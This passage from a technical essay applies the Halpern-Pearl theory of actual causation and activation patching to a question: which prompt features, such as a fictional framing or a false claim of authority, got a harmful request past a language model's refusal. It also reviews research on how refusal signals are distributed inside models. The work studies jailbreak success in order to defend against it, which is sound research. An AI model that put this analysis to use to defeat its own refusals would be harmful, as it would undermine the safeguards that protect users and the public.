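The method does not solve the problem of preemption. Suppose we keep R in place and include both mediators, F and A, alongside P and S. If the typical case has neither the framing nor the claim, each of the four variables gets 1/4, whether P preempts S or the two overdetermine the harm. The Halpern-Pearl definition distinguishes these cases by holding a mediator at its actual value, whereas this method switches it to its typical value.

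Lee and colleagues also prove that observational data alone can't narrow the range of possible values. Experiments can narrow it, and investigators can run them on prompts. But the results may still give only bounds, as with the probability of necessity.

The choice of a typical case also makes responsibility harder to assign. Lee and colleagues want unusual causes to get more credit, so that lightning counts for more than oxygen in explaining a forest fire. But if a developer puts the fictional framing in an app's standing instructions, every typical conversation in that app contains it. Switching to the typical value then changes nothing, so the framing gets no credit, however many harmful answers it leads to. To avoid this, we would have to compare the prompt with one that lacks the framing, even though no user of the app ever sends one.

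## How much computation the search for causes takes

To identify or grade causes, we need to know how combinations of changes affect the outcome. A prompt with three features has eight combinations, and each extra feature doubles the number, so a complete search soon becomes impractical. Faster searches can miss causes.

### What complexity theory implies

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with their size. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that we can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. One example is satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. A choice that works is easy to check but may be hard to find. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has evidence that we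 can check in polynomial time. In a Σ2 problem, the answer is "yes" if some choice works against every possible response, so even a correct choice may be hard to check. Π2 contains the Σ2 problems with their "yes" and "no" answers swapped.

D1 problems combine one condition from NP with one from co-NP. An example is checking whether the largest group of mutual friends in a network has exactly ten people, which requires that the network contain a group of ten but no group of eleven. D2 combines Σ2 and Π2 in the same way. A problem is complete for a class if it is in the class and at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any problem complete for one of these classes.

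The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a given event, or set of events, is a cause:

| Definition | Set of events | Single event |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Does not arise | Σ2-complete, or NP-complete if all variables are binary |
| Updated | D2-complete | Σ2-complete |
| Modified | D1-complete | NP-complete |

Eiter and Lukasiewicz proved the results for the original definition, Aleksandrowicz and colleagues proved those for the updated one, and Halpern proved those for the modified one. The differences come mainly from AC2. The two earlier definitions require some choice of W and its values for which the outcome still holds however other variables are restored, which is the form of a Σ2 problem. Eiter and Lukasiewicz showed that the original definition doesn't need the restoration check if all variables are binary. Binary variables don't simplify the updated definition in this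 way, because it also requires checking every subset of W.

The modified definition has no second test. Given the right W and the right alternative value for the suspected cause, we can check AC2 by solving the equations once, so AC2 is in NP. AC3 is in co-NP because we can quickly show that a set fails it by giving a smaller subset that satisfies AC2, along with that subset's W and alternative value.

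Halpern shows that the single-event problem is NP-hard by turning satisfiability into a question about causes. Given any formula ψ with variables X₁ to Xₙ, he builds a causal model in which the context determines X₀, every other Xᵢ takes the value of X₀, and Y = X₀ ∧ ψ. In the actual context X₀ is 0, so all the variables are 0.

To test whether X₀ = 0 caused Y = 0, we change X₀ to 1. Every Xᵢ then becomes 1 except those we hold at 0. The variables we hold at 0 are the false variables in the formula ψ, and Y becomes 1 exactly when this assignment makes ψ true. For example, let ψ mean that exactly one of X₁ and X₂ is true. Changing X₀ alone makes both true, so Y stays at 0. If we also hold X₁ at 0, ψ is true and Y becomes 1. In general, X₀ = 0 is a cause if and only if ψ is satisfiable, so a fast test for causes would also be a fast test for satisfiability.

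The difficulty in this proof comes from choosing which mediators to hold fixed. A flat model has no mediators, so we can test a single prompt feature with one intervention. Checking AC3 for a set of features is still hard. Kelly and Chockler prove that it is co-NP-complete to decide whether a set of pixels is a necessary explanation, the image version of an irreducible edit.

Investigators usually want to know whether a sentence is part of any cause, not whether a particular set of sentences is a cause. To be part of a cause, the sentence must belong to some set that stops the harm when changed, while changing any smaller part of that set does not. Checking this again has the form of a Σ2 problem, so the modified definition may lose some of its computational advantage when we ask about parts of causes.

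Aleksandrowicz and colleagues compute degrees of responsibility by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. With 20 features, this takes at most five rounds, although each round requires solving a problem about as hard as deciding causation.

### Counting runs of the language model

The complexity results describe how computing time grows with the size of the equations. We have no usable equations for a language model, so we have to run it on each version of the prompt. Suppose a prompt has 20 features and we generate 100 answers to each version:

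| Sets of features removed | Versions of the prompt | Generations | Time at one second each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singles | 20 | 2,000 | 33 minutes |
| Singles and pairs | 210 | 21,000 | 6 hours |
| Singles, pairs and triples | 1,350 | 135,000 | 38 hours |
| All subsets | 1,048,576 | About 105 million | 3.3 years |

Running many generations in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. In a flat model, a search of sets of up to three features finds every feature with a responsibility of at least 1/3, because each belongs to a cause with three members or fewer. If four appeals were each enough to get a harmful answer, the search would miss them.

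We can reduce these numbers without losing any causes. If removing the request alone stops the harm, no other irreducible edit removes the request, so we can leave it in place and search the other 19 features. Each but-for cause we find this way halves the number of subsets to search. If an edit succeeds only when fewer than 5 of 100 answers are harmful, we can also stop testing it at the fifth harmful answer. When the true rate of harmful answers is 20 in 100, this takes about 25 generations on average instead of 100.

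Merging features saves more computation. With ten features, testing every subset takes about 102,000 generations, which is fewer than testing subsets of up to three features when there are 20. But merging can hide overdetermination, as it did when we treated the fictional framing and the claim of authority as a single cover story.

### Finding one irreducible edit

Finding a single irreducible edit takes much less computation if removing more features never restores the harm, a property called monotonicity. We start by removing all 20 features, which we assume stops the harm, and then put them back one at a time. We leave each feature in unless the harm returns, in which case we remove it permanently. After 20 tests, or 2,000 generations, the features still missing form an irreducible edit. When we tested each of these features, putting it back restored the harm even though all the others,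 and possibly more, were missing. By monotonicity, putting it back now would also restore the harm.

The order in which we put parts of the prompt back determines which edit we find. In the running example, H = R ∧ (P ∨ S). If we put the request (R) back first, there is no harm, so it stays. Putting back either the framing (P) or the claim (S) then restores the harm, so we leave both out and the result is {P, S}. If we put R back last, the result is {R}. To find out what got the request past the refusal, we should put the request back first.

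If the edit is small, we can run fewer tests by putting back many features at once. We order the features and use binary search to find the first one whose return restores the harm. That takes at most five tests for 20 features. We leave that feature out, put back the ones before it, and check whether putting back all the later ones restores the harm. If it does, we repeat the search among the later ones. An edit of two features takes at most 12 tests, but an edit of four can take more than 20.

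Both methods are sensitive to random variation because each test depends on the results of earlier ones. If each of 20 tests had a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 64%.

Monotonicity can also fail. In Kelly and Chockler's example, a few extra pixels changed a classifier's answer from ladybug to newt. Kelly and Chockler consider methods that find explanations by logical proof unsuitable for images, because these methods usually need a monotonic or linear classifier to be efficient.

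A prompt could behave similarly. Suppose a model answers a bare request, but refuses if a note warns that the topic is dangerous (W), unless there is also a fictional framing:

H = R ∧ (P ∨ ¬W).

With all three present, removing the framing stops the harm, but removing the warning as well brings it back. If we keep the request and begin by removing everything else, the model still gives the harmful answer, so the search can't start. We might then wrongly conclude that nothing besides the request mattered, even though {P} is an irreducible edit.

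We can check a proposed edit without assuming monotonicity by testing every smaller part of it. This takes 2 tests for an edit with two members, 30 for one with five and 1,022 for one with ten. The check therefore needs little computation for the small edits that investigators are most likely to report, but it doesn't find edits that the search missed.

### Finding all of them

Listing every irreducible edit can be impractical even with monotonicity. Suppose a prompt has 20 features that push equally toward a harmful answer, and any 11 of them are enough to produce it. Removing any ten prevents the harm, but removing fewer does not, so each of the 184,756 ways to choose ten features is an irreducible edit. This is the maximum number for 20 features, because no irreducible edit can contain another.

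To be sure of the list, we would also have to test all 167,960 sets of nine, since any of them might have been enough. That brings the total to 352,716 versions of the prompt, or about 35 million generations. Monotonicity therefore saves only two thirds of the work in this case. A person could summarise the result as "any ten of the 20", but a search can't use that shortcut unless it assumes the nudges are interchangeable.

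Most prompts are probably simpler. Suppose we add 17 irrelevant sentences to the running example. Repeating the 20-test search in different orders would soon give {R} and {P, S}. With monotonicity, we can confirm that there are no others using only four versions of the prompt:

- Without R, there is no harm.
- Without P and S, there is no harm.
- With only R and P, there is harm.
- With only R and S, there is harm.

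The first two show that any removal containing {R} or {P, S} stops the harm. Any other removal leaves R in place along with P or S, and the last two show that the harm then continues. These 400 generations determine the result for all 1,048,576 subsets. This shortcut follows from the equations, but an investigator would need evidence that the language model is monotonic before relying on it.

### How mediators multiply the search

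A witness can hold any subset of the mediators fixed, and ten mediators have 1,024 subsets. Testing 20 features one at a time with every subset of mediators takes 20,480 versions, or about 2 million generations at 100 per version. Testing every subset of features with every subset of mediators takes over a billion versions, or about 107 billion generations.

The earlier definitions require a larger search because they also allow us to hold mediators at values they did not actually have. We can leave each binary mediator free, hold it at 0 or hold it at 1, so ten mediators give 59,049 combinations.

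If the mediators don't affect one another, we only need to consider those that change when we remove the feature. If removing the framing changes only three of the ten, we have eight subsets to try instead of 1,024. This shortcut can miss a witness when one mediator affects another, because holding the first fixed may change the second.

### Ranking features before searching

ReX, a tool by Chockler and colleagues for explaining image classifiers, avoids a complete search by first estimating which regions matter. It works as follows:

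1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Mask every combination of rectangles and run the classifier on each result. This takes 14 runs, leaving out the original image and the fully masked one.
3. Give each rectangle a degree of responsibility based on how many others must be masked before it makes a difference.
4. Divide the most responsible rectangles again, and continue until the pieces are very small.
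5. Repeat with other random divisions and average the scores of each pixel.
6. Starting from a fully masked image, reveal the pixels from the highest score to the lowest until the classifier gives the original label.

Chockler and colleagues prove that the number of runs grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels, rather than doubling with each added pixel. The approach would help most with prompts that have many features. A prompt of 1,024 words has 524,800 single words and pairs. If only one quarter of the text mattered at each stage, a ReX-style search would need five stages of 14 tests, or 1,400 tests over 20 random divisions. If every part needed further division, it would need about 95,000 tests. With only 20 features, dividing every part further would take at least 1,400 tests over 20 random divisions, slightly more than testing all single features, pairs and triples.

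The saving depends on the assumption that the most responsible pixels lie in the most responsible regions. Chockler and colleagues say this assumption can fail in principle, especially for images designed to fool a classifier, but that they don't see it fail in practice. Overdetermined prompts could be more of a problem. If R, P and S are in different quarters of the prompt, R's quarter has responsibility 1 and the other two have 1/2. A search that divided only the quarters with responsibility above 1/2 would discard P and S, the two features that kept the model from refusing.

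The last step of ReX also looks for pixels that are enough to produce the label, not for pixels whose removal changes it. It never checks whether a pixel it added earlier has become unnecessary, so the result may not be minimal. In the running example, it would return {R, P} or {R, S}, depending on how it broke the tie between P and S.

Kelly and Chockler extend the method by removing pixels from the original image in the order they reveal them in the masked one. They stop when the revealed pixels produce the label and the pixels left in the original do not. This takes about 6 to 16 seconds per image, depending on the classifier. In the running example, the result would still be {R, P} or {R, S}, because removing R is enough to stop the harm. Either result would leave out S or P, which are equally important.

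### Sampling witnesses

Probabilistic Causal Impact draws witnesses at random instead of trying them all. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak and colleagues tested how it scales by combining several copies of the Suzy and Billy story. Each copy has two throwers and two mediator variables that record whose rock hits. The outcome is that every bottle shatters, and the method must identify which throw was responsible for each bottle.

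An exact search had to consider 9 combinations of suspects and witnesses for one bottle, 225 for two, 3,969 for three and 65,025 for four. It reached the one-hour time limit at four bottles (17 variables). The sampling method changed up to four throws at a time and held all but a few mediators fixed. It reached 73 to 145 variables, depending on the number of samples, and examined at most a few hundred different combinations at each size.

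The sampling method's accuracy stayed above 0.85 up to about 60 variables according to one passage, and up to between 73 and 89 according to another. A threshold of 0.85 is lower than it appears, because a method can come close to it while guessing in every case where both candidate causes are present. Suppose a bottle shatters because only Suzy threw, only Billy threw or both threw, and the three cases are equally common. A method that gets the first two right and guesses in the third will score 0.83 on average. Across problem sizes, the sampling method averaged 0.94 when it held mediators fixed and 0.86 when it did not. This difference is better evidence that witnesses help to detect preemption.

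The benchmark is also unusually convenient because its bottles are independent, so holding one bottle's mediators fixed never hides the cause of another bottle's shattering. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that this independence explains some of the good results, and that rare witnesses can take as much computation to find by sampling as by a complete search. If only one of 1,024 subsets of mediators shows that the harm depends on the framing, we would need about 3,000 random draws for a 95% chance of finding it, whereas trying each subset once would take at most 1,024 trials.

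When the method was applied to a deployed model that estimates house prices, the scores settled after about 25,000 samples, which took around an hour for a batch of 50 properties on ordinary hardware. The same samples can be used to score every suspected cause. However, the causal model was already available and took much less computation to run than a large language model.

### Using the shape of the causal model

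Lee and Bareinboim give an exact algorithm for their own productive definition of causation, not the Halpern-Pearl one. It follows each path from the suspected cause to the outcome and checks whether every variable along the path is itself a cause. They prove that the search for witnesses can ignore every variable that doesn't affect something on the path. The algorithm also stores its results to avoid checking the same variable twice in the same model.

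The saving depends on k, the most variables that feed directly into any one variable, and L, the number of steps in the longest path. The outcome can have at most k + k² + … + kᴸ variables upstream of it. If k and L are fixed, the running time grows only polynomially with the total number of variables, but the part that depends on k and L can still be enormous. With binary variables, k = 2 and L = 3 allow up to 14 upstream variables and about 4.8 million combinations of witness values, while k = 3 and L = 3 allow up to 39 variables and about 4 × 10¹⁸ combinations.

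Lee and Bareinboim's tests were more encouraging than these worst cases. The new algorithm's median running time was under a second on random causal models with 20 binary variables and k of at most 3. Their programs for the modified Halpern-Pearl definition and two other definitions exceeded a ten-second limit on models with more than about 12 variables. The Halpern-Pearl program had a harder task, though, because it checked whether an event was part of any cause, including causes with several members. The new algorithm's advantage shrank as k increased.

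A flat model of a prompt is the worst case for this method, because every feature feeds directly into the outcome. With 20 features, k is 20, and the other 19 features are all possible witnesses. Even if we ignore settings that leave a feature at its actual value, we must consider 524,288 combinations for each suspected cause.

A layered model can have a much smaller k. In the model where the framing blocks the claim of authority, no variable depends directly on more than three others. If 20 sentences affected the answer only through a few mediators, each depending on only a few sentences, an exact search might be feasible. But we can't assume this structure just to make the search faster.

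## Tracing causes through the model's internal activations

The Halpern-Pearl definition can distinguish preemption from overdetermination only if the causal model contains mediators, and most candidate mediators for a language model are inside the network. Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and revise that list in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms each token's information separately. Both blocks add their results to a running total called the residual stream, and the total after the last layer determines the next token. The numbers these parts produce on a particular run are called activations. Researchers can record and overwrite them while the model runs.

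### Direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis separates the effect of a change that passes through a chosen mediator from the effect that takes other routes. Let x be the harmful prompt, x* an edited version of it, and M a set of activations, which take the values M(x) and M(x*) on the two runs. H(x, m) is 1 if the model gives a harmful answer to x while we hold M at m, and 0 if it doesn't. Starting from the harmful run, we can define three effects of the edit:

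- Total effect: H(x) − H(x*). We change the prompt and let everything else follow.
- Indirect effect through M: H(x) − H(x, M(x*)). We keep the prompt and give M the values it would have had after the edit.
- Direct effect: H(x) − H(x*, M(x)). We change the prompt and keep M at its original values.

Researchers measure the last two by activation patching, which here means copying activation values from one run of the model into another. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes reserving the term for this method, though some researchers also use it for setting activations to zero or to an average.

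The total, indirect and direct effects can differ. Suppose the fictional framing (P) preempts the claim of authority (S), and the mediator M is A, the model's acceptance of the user's authority. Removing the framing alone has a total effect of 0. The indirect effect is also 0, because switching A on in the original run only adds a second reason to comply. But the direct effect is 1, because the model refuses when the framing is removed and A is held at 0.

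### How a patch becomes a witness

That direct effect is also what the Halpern-Pearl definition looks for. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe a run of a language model as a deterministic causal model whose variables are activations, and patching as an intervention that sets some of them. If we add the prompt features as variables and fix the sampler's random choices, we can test whether a feature X caused a harmful answer as follows:

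1. Run the original prompt, confirm that the answer is harmful, and record the activations. This establishes AC1.
2. Choose a set W of activations. Their recorded values are the actual values w.
3. Change X in the prompt and run the model again, pasting in w. This is the intervention [X ← x′, W ← w].
4. If the harm disappears, AC2 holds, and W, w and x′ are a witness.

If X is a single feature, AC3 holds automatically. The only smaller set is the empty one, and restoring activations to their actual values without changing the prompt still produces the harmful output. One successful patch therefore shows that the feature was an actual cause on that occasion, given this choice of variables.

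In the usual patching experiment, researchers run the model on the harmful prompt and replace some of its activations with those from a harmless run. If the harmful answer disappears, the replaced activations were a but-for cause of it, or at least contained one. This identifies which part of the network mattered, but not which part of the prompt.

A third kind of experiment starts from a harmless run, pastes in activations from the harmful one and checks whether the harm returns. If it does, those activations were enough to produce the harm in that setting. The table applies all three to the running example, with the request left in place:

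| Prompt we run | Activation we paste in | P preempts S | P and S overdetermine the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | F from a run without P or S | Harm | Harm |
| Original | A from a run without P or S | Harm | Harm |
| Without P | A from the original run | No harm | Harm |
| Without P or S | F from the original run | Harm | Harm |
| Without P or S | A from the original run | No harm | Harm |

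F is the model's acceptance of the request as fiction. The usual experiment, in the top two rows, shows no effect under either preemption or overdetermination. We can distinguish them only by pasting A from the original run into a run without the framing. These results follow from the equations, but in a real model we would have to identify which activations correspond to F and A.

Deleting a framing removes the token positions where some of the recorded activations belong, so it's easier to replace the framing with neutral text that has the same number of tokens. Answer positions are also a problem, because their recorded activations belong to words that the edited run may never produce. An investigator could patch only the prompt's positions, or treat the start of the answer as the outcome if that is where the model complies or refuses.

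Mechanistic Validity's *A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)* proposes a related test for the components of a network. The test works on single prompts because an average effect of 0.5 over 100 inputs could mean a moderate contribution to all of them or a decisive one to half. Like the earlier definitions, it allows components to be held fixed at values they did not actually have. The program for running it is still a stub.

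### A study of harmful prompts

Ganguli and Moraffah applied the usual experiment to a modified version of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. A language model had made a harmless partner for each request by changing a few keywords, so that instructions for a bomb became instructions for a cake. They scored each set of patched activations M by

IE(M) = |P_hf − P_hl| − |P*_hf(M) − P_hl|.

P_hf and P_hl are the probabilities of each possible next token after the harmful and harmless prompts, and P*_hf(M) is the same for the harmful prompt with the patch. |P − Q| is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in P and Q, and is at most 2. The score is positive if the patch brings the model's next-token probabilities closer to those for the harmless prompt.

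Ganguli and Moraffah tested six Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Scores were near zero in the middle layers, positive in the late layers and negative in the last layer. Late MLP blocks scored about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.25 in Qwen2.5-3B, but only 0.05 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Most attention blocks scored close to zero. They conclude that late MLP blocks generate the harmful content and a signal about it, and that a sparse set of neurons in the last layer acts on the signal as a gate.

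The neuron results don't support the description "sparse". Patching small groups of neurons changed the scores by about one part in ten thousand, with no statistically significant peak in most models. If a few neurons acted as a gate, patching the right group should have had a large effect. Small effects everywhere are more consistent with a function that is distributed across many neurons or duplicated among them.

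The layer results are also hard to interpret. The paper describes replacing all of a layer's hidden states with those from the harmless run. Replacing the whole residual stream after any layer would make the rest of the calculation identical to the harmless run, so every layer should get the highest possible score. Scores near or below zero mean that the replacement was incomplete, and the pattern across layers may partly reflect what the replacement left out.

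Another problem is that the score measures a change in the next token, not in whether the answer is harmful. In the paper's detailed example, patching layer 22 changed the most likely token from "calor" to "shelter". Ganguli and Moraffah interpret such changes as bypassing the model's safeguards, but neither word is recognisably a refusal or the start of a dangerous tutorial. They also used the results to choose three layers for steering the model away from harm, which improved its defences by about 4%. To show that the location mattered, we would need to compare this with steering three other layers.

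The main limitation for our purposes is the choice of partner prompts. Changing "bomb" to "cake" replaces the request, R, so the experiment can at best locate the activations through which the request affects the answer. Ganguli and Moraffah found the largest effects at the final quarter of the prompt's tokens. A simpler explanation than theirs is that a transformer predicts the next token from the last position, so whatever matters for the prediction has to be there by the late layers. They suggest that phrases such as "in a video game" may recast a harmful request in the final quarter, but their published examples contain no such phrases. To find out how a framing got a request past a refusal, we should compare against a run that contains the same request without the framing.

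### What tests of one component can miss

Mueller explains how overdetermination could cause such tests to miss components. Suppose two neurons both excite a third, whose response levels off once either is active. Switching off just one of the two barely changes the third neuron's response, so a search that tests neurons one at a time will discard both.

Mueller says that in cases of preemption, simple tests would find the component that produced the effect but not its backup, unless we had already disabled the first component. This is true only if the backup restores the effect incompletely. Suzy's throw fails a simple test because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway. Suppose that a component raises the model's score for complying from 0 to 5, and that its backup raises the score to 4 if the component fails. Removing the component lowers the score by 1, so a graded measure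 detects it but understates its contribution fivefold. If the model complies whenever the score is above 2, a test that records only whether the model complied will miss the component.

The third problem is that one event can depend on a second, and the second on a third, without the first depending on the third. In an example that Mueller takes from Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. This is another short circuit, like the licence that triggered a safety check and then satisfied it. Even if an investigator shows that a sentence in the prompt changes an MLP block's activations, and that those activations change whether the answer is harmful, the sentence may have made no difference to the harm.

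Halpern gives sufficient conditions for the inference to be valid. In one set, every path from the cause to the effect runs through the mediator, and the cause can give the mediator any of its possible values. Mueller doubts that single neurons or attention heads often meet such conditions, because a network has so many parallel paths. Every path does pass through the residual stream as a whole, but it is too large to interpret.

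Mueller nevertheless recommends keeping components that affect only other components. In Pythia 70M, a small model, an earlier search had found a feature that continues numbered lists but had not shown what activated it. When Mueller searched for causes of that feature's activation instead of causes of the output, the results included detectors for numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

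Testing in both directions would recover many redundant components. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the connections in a network by how their inputs combine. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them. Pasting altered activations into the original run ("noising") finds every input to an AND gate but not every input to an OR gate. Pasting original activations into the altered run ("denoising") does the opposite. Both methods find the inputs to an ADDER gate. Chen and colleagues compare the two results to sort the connections into the three types without testing every combination. They found that OR gates typically link backup paths for the same function.

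The bottom two rows of the earlier table are denoising tests. They detect both routes when the harm is overdetermined, but only the route through fiction when the framing preempts the claim. The witness test also pastes original activations into an altered run, but its positive result is the opposite one, in which the edited prompt still produces harm and the patch removes it.

### Backup components and self-repair

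One known case of preemption that Mueller cites comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. Researchers studied how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name into the answer. When the researchers disabled these heads, others, which they called backup name movers, did more of the copying. Later studies found similar behaviour elsewhere and named it the Hydra effect, or self-repair. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the most systematic of these studies concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

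Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components were already opposing the other component before it failed, and don't switch on in response to the failure. Removing that component also removes the opposition, which looks like compensation. They call a component that opposes another in this way a counterweight.

To test this, they asked four models whether statements were true and identified one or two neurons in each that together carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal in these core neurons by a dose λ. At λ = 1 the neurons keep their original values, at λ = −1 they take the values from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at λ = 0 they are halfway between. A backup that switched on only after a failure would do nothing until the signal fell below some level. A counterweight should follow a straight line:

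E(λ) = own + γλ,

where E is the downstream component's contribution to the verdict, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ is negative for a counterweight.

Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variation at intermediate doses, depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. These proportions may not be typical, because in the four larger models Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose output favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity. The task also involved judging facts rather than refusing requests.

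If they are right, some textbook cases of preemption in language models are really cases of partial cancellation. The Halpern-Pearl definition doesn't distinguish the two, because in both cases an effect may appear when we hold the second component at its original value. As a result, we can attribute a harmful output to the wrong part of a prompt when we use the definition.

### Redundancy in refusal

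More recently, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) studied redundancy in refusal, which is closer to our subject. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, they looked for the blocks that build up the internal signal for refusal in four models. Between 28% and 48% of the relevant blocks accounted for 88% or more of the effect of manipulating the whole signal. The remaining blocks had almost no effect in two models but some effect in the other two. Siu and colleagues warn that removing one block can make others compensate, which changes how important each one appears.

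They also found that attention blocks contributed most to separating harmful from harmless requests, while some MLP blocks worked against refusal. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ganguli and Moraffah's emphasis on MLP blocks, because the two studies used different models and measured different things. One tracked a refusal signal, and the other how the next token changed when the topic changed.

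*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) gives more direct evidence that different parts of a model can do the same job. In four models, two methods each chose the most important 1% of neurons. Only 3% to 6% of the neurons chosen by either method were chosen by both, yet changing either set made the models refuse. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) creates such redundancy on purpose by training a model to have several internal signals that can each trigger a refusal. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls overdetermination "ubiquitous" in biological and artificial neural networks.

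Redundant refusals are not the same as redundant causes of harm. Suppose three signals, D₁, D₂ and D₃, can each make the model refuse:

refusal = D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ D₃, so H = R ∧ ¬D₁ ∧ ¬D₂ ∧ ¬D₃.

When the model refuses with all three signals active, the refusal is overdetermined, so removing one signal doesn't change the outcome. When it gives a harmful answer, all three signals must have been off. Any one of them would have stopped the answer, so the absence of each is a but-for cause of the harm. If the framing switched off D₁ and the claim of authority switched off D₂ and D₃, each of those features is a but-for cause too. Extra safeguards can therefore make harmful answers easier to attribute, as long as no single feature disables all of them.

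This also suggests an experiment in which we could run the bare request, record each refusal signal, and paste each one separately into the harmful run. If the equations above describe the model, any one of them should restore the refusal. This is a better test than copying activations from a harmless prompt, which doesn't trigger a refusal, so it has no refusal signal to copy.

### States the model never reaches by itself

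A patch can combine activations that would never occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a value from one run may be incompatible with the context of the other. The output may then change because the model is in an abnormal state rather than because of a real dependence.

We can't avoid this problem by choosing only natural patches. A patch can reveal a hidden dependence only if it puts the model in a state that the edited prompt would not have produced, since otherwise it changes nothing. But sometimes another prompt produces nearly the same state, as removing both the framing and the claim does in the preemption example. If the model refuses in that run too, we have less reason to think the patch itself caused the refusal.

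Unnatural states are also informative for the same reason. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider two components, where the output y of the first affects the output z of the second. Suppose that z = my + c when the model runs normally, and that the original values are y₀ and z₀. If we patch only the first component, z follows along the line my + c. If we patch only the second, y stays at y₀. Now suppose that the model's answer also depends on the term

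(y − y₀)(z − my − c).

This term is zero in every state that we can reach by patching one component at a time, so such patches cannot detect it. A witness test can change the first component while holding the second at z₀. The term then equals −m(y − y₀)², which is nonzero whenever the first component affects the second.

How much single patches miss depends on how complicated the mechanism might be. If the answer could depend on any cubic polynomial in the components' outputs, and each component affects the next linearly, single patches leave 30% of the dimensions of the space of such polynomials untested for two components and 71% for five. Real connections are not exactly linear, and in 185 recorded pairs of attention outputs from three models, single patches could in principle detect every cubic interaction. But in 171 of those pairs, the interaction that the connection predicted was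 over ten times as visible, in mean square, when Kadu and colleagues patched both components at once.

Hidden interactions may still be small. Kadu and colleagues also tested whether the effect of a name mover head in GPT-2 small changes when an earlier head changes. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.6% of its typical size, and a replication with 24 new prompts gave similarly small changes. They call this result exploratory because the comparison with control heads was inconclusive. It also covers only one part of one model.

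### Verdicts that depend on the size of the components

The choice between neurons, blocks and whole layers can change the result, much as the choice between words and sentences does in a prompt. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that switching off a single unit that tracks a grammatical distinction barely changed a model's predictions. The distinction was spread across many units. The paper argues that we will underestimate the importance of the direction these units share unless we remove it from all of them at once.

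Components can also be too large to serve as witnesses. If we edit the prompt but paste in the whole residual stream after some layer from the harmful run, the rest of the calculation repeats that run exactly. The output is still harmful, so a whole layer can never be a witness. A single block can fail for a similar reason if it carries both the acceptance of the fiction and the acceptance of the user's authority, because holding it at its original values to keep the backup off also keeps the main route on.

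### Routes that cancel

We are more likely to find a witness when the components are small, but some of these witnesses will be misleading. Suppose a polite greeting adds 2 to the model's score for complying through one neuron and subtracts 2 through another. The score is 1 with or without the greeting, and the model complies whenever the score is above 0. If we delete the greeting but hold the second neuron at −2, the score falls to −1 and the model refuses. The greeting is therefore an actual cause of the harm under the Halpern-Pearl definition, just as a switch or a short circuit can be. With thousands of neurons, an extensive search might find a witness for almost any sentence.

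Requiring a cause to belong to at least one irreducible edit would rule out the greeting. Counterweights cause a subtler error that this check doesn't catch. Suppose the framing (P) creates a signal of 2, a counterweight subtracts half of that signal, and the claim of authority (S) adds 0.5. The model again complies with the request if the total is above 0:

| Intervention | Signal from P | Counterweight | From S | Total | Harm? |
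|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Remove P | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Remove S | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Remove P and S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Remove P and hold the counterweight at −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | No |

Both features were active and either alone was enough to cause the harm, so it was overdetermined. But the last row is a witness for P alone, and AC3 requires causes to be minimal, so S cannot be part of a larger cause that includes P. The verdict is the same as for preemption, although nothing blocked the claim. If a developer wrote the framing and a user added the claim, the user would escape responsibility because of a counterweight unrelated to the claim.

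A denoising test would reveal the mistake. If we run the request without either feature and paste in the claim's contribution from the harmful run, the total is 0.5 and the harm returns. In true preemption, the claim's route was inactive in the harmful run, so there would be nothing to paste. So an investigator who finds a witness for one feature should also check whether the other feature's route was active before ruling it out as a cause.

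With so many possible patches, a search may also find a witness by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues warn that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A search for witnesses therefore needs a control. We could run the same search on a harmless edit, such as a changed comma, and count how often it finds a witness.

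### Working without a complete account

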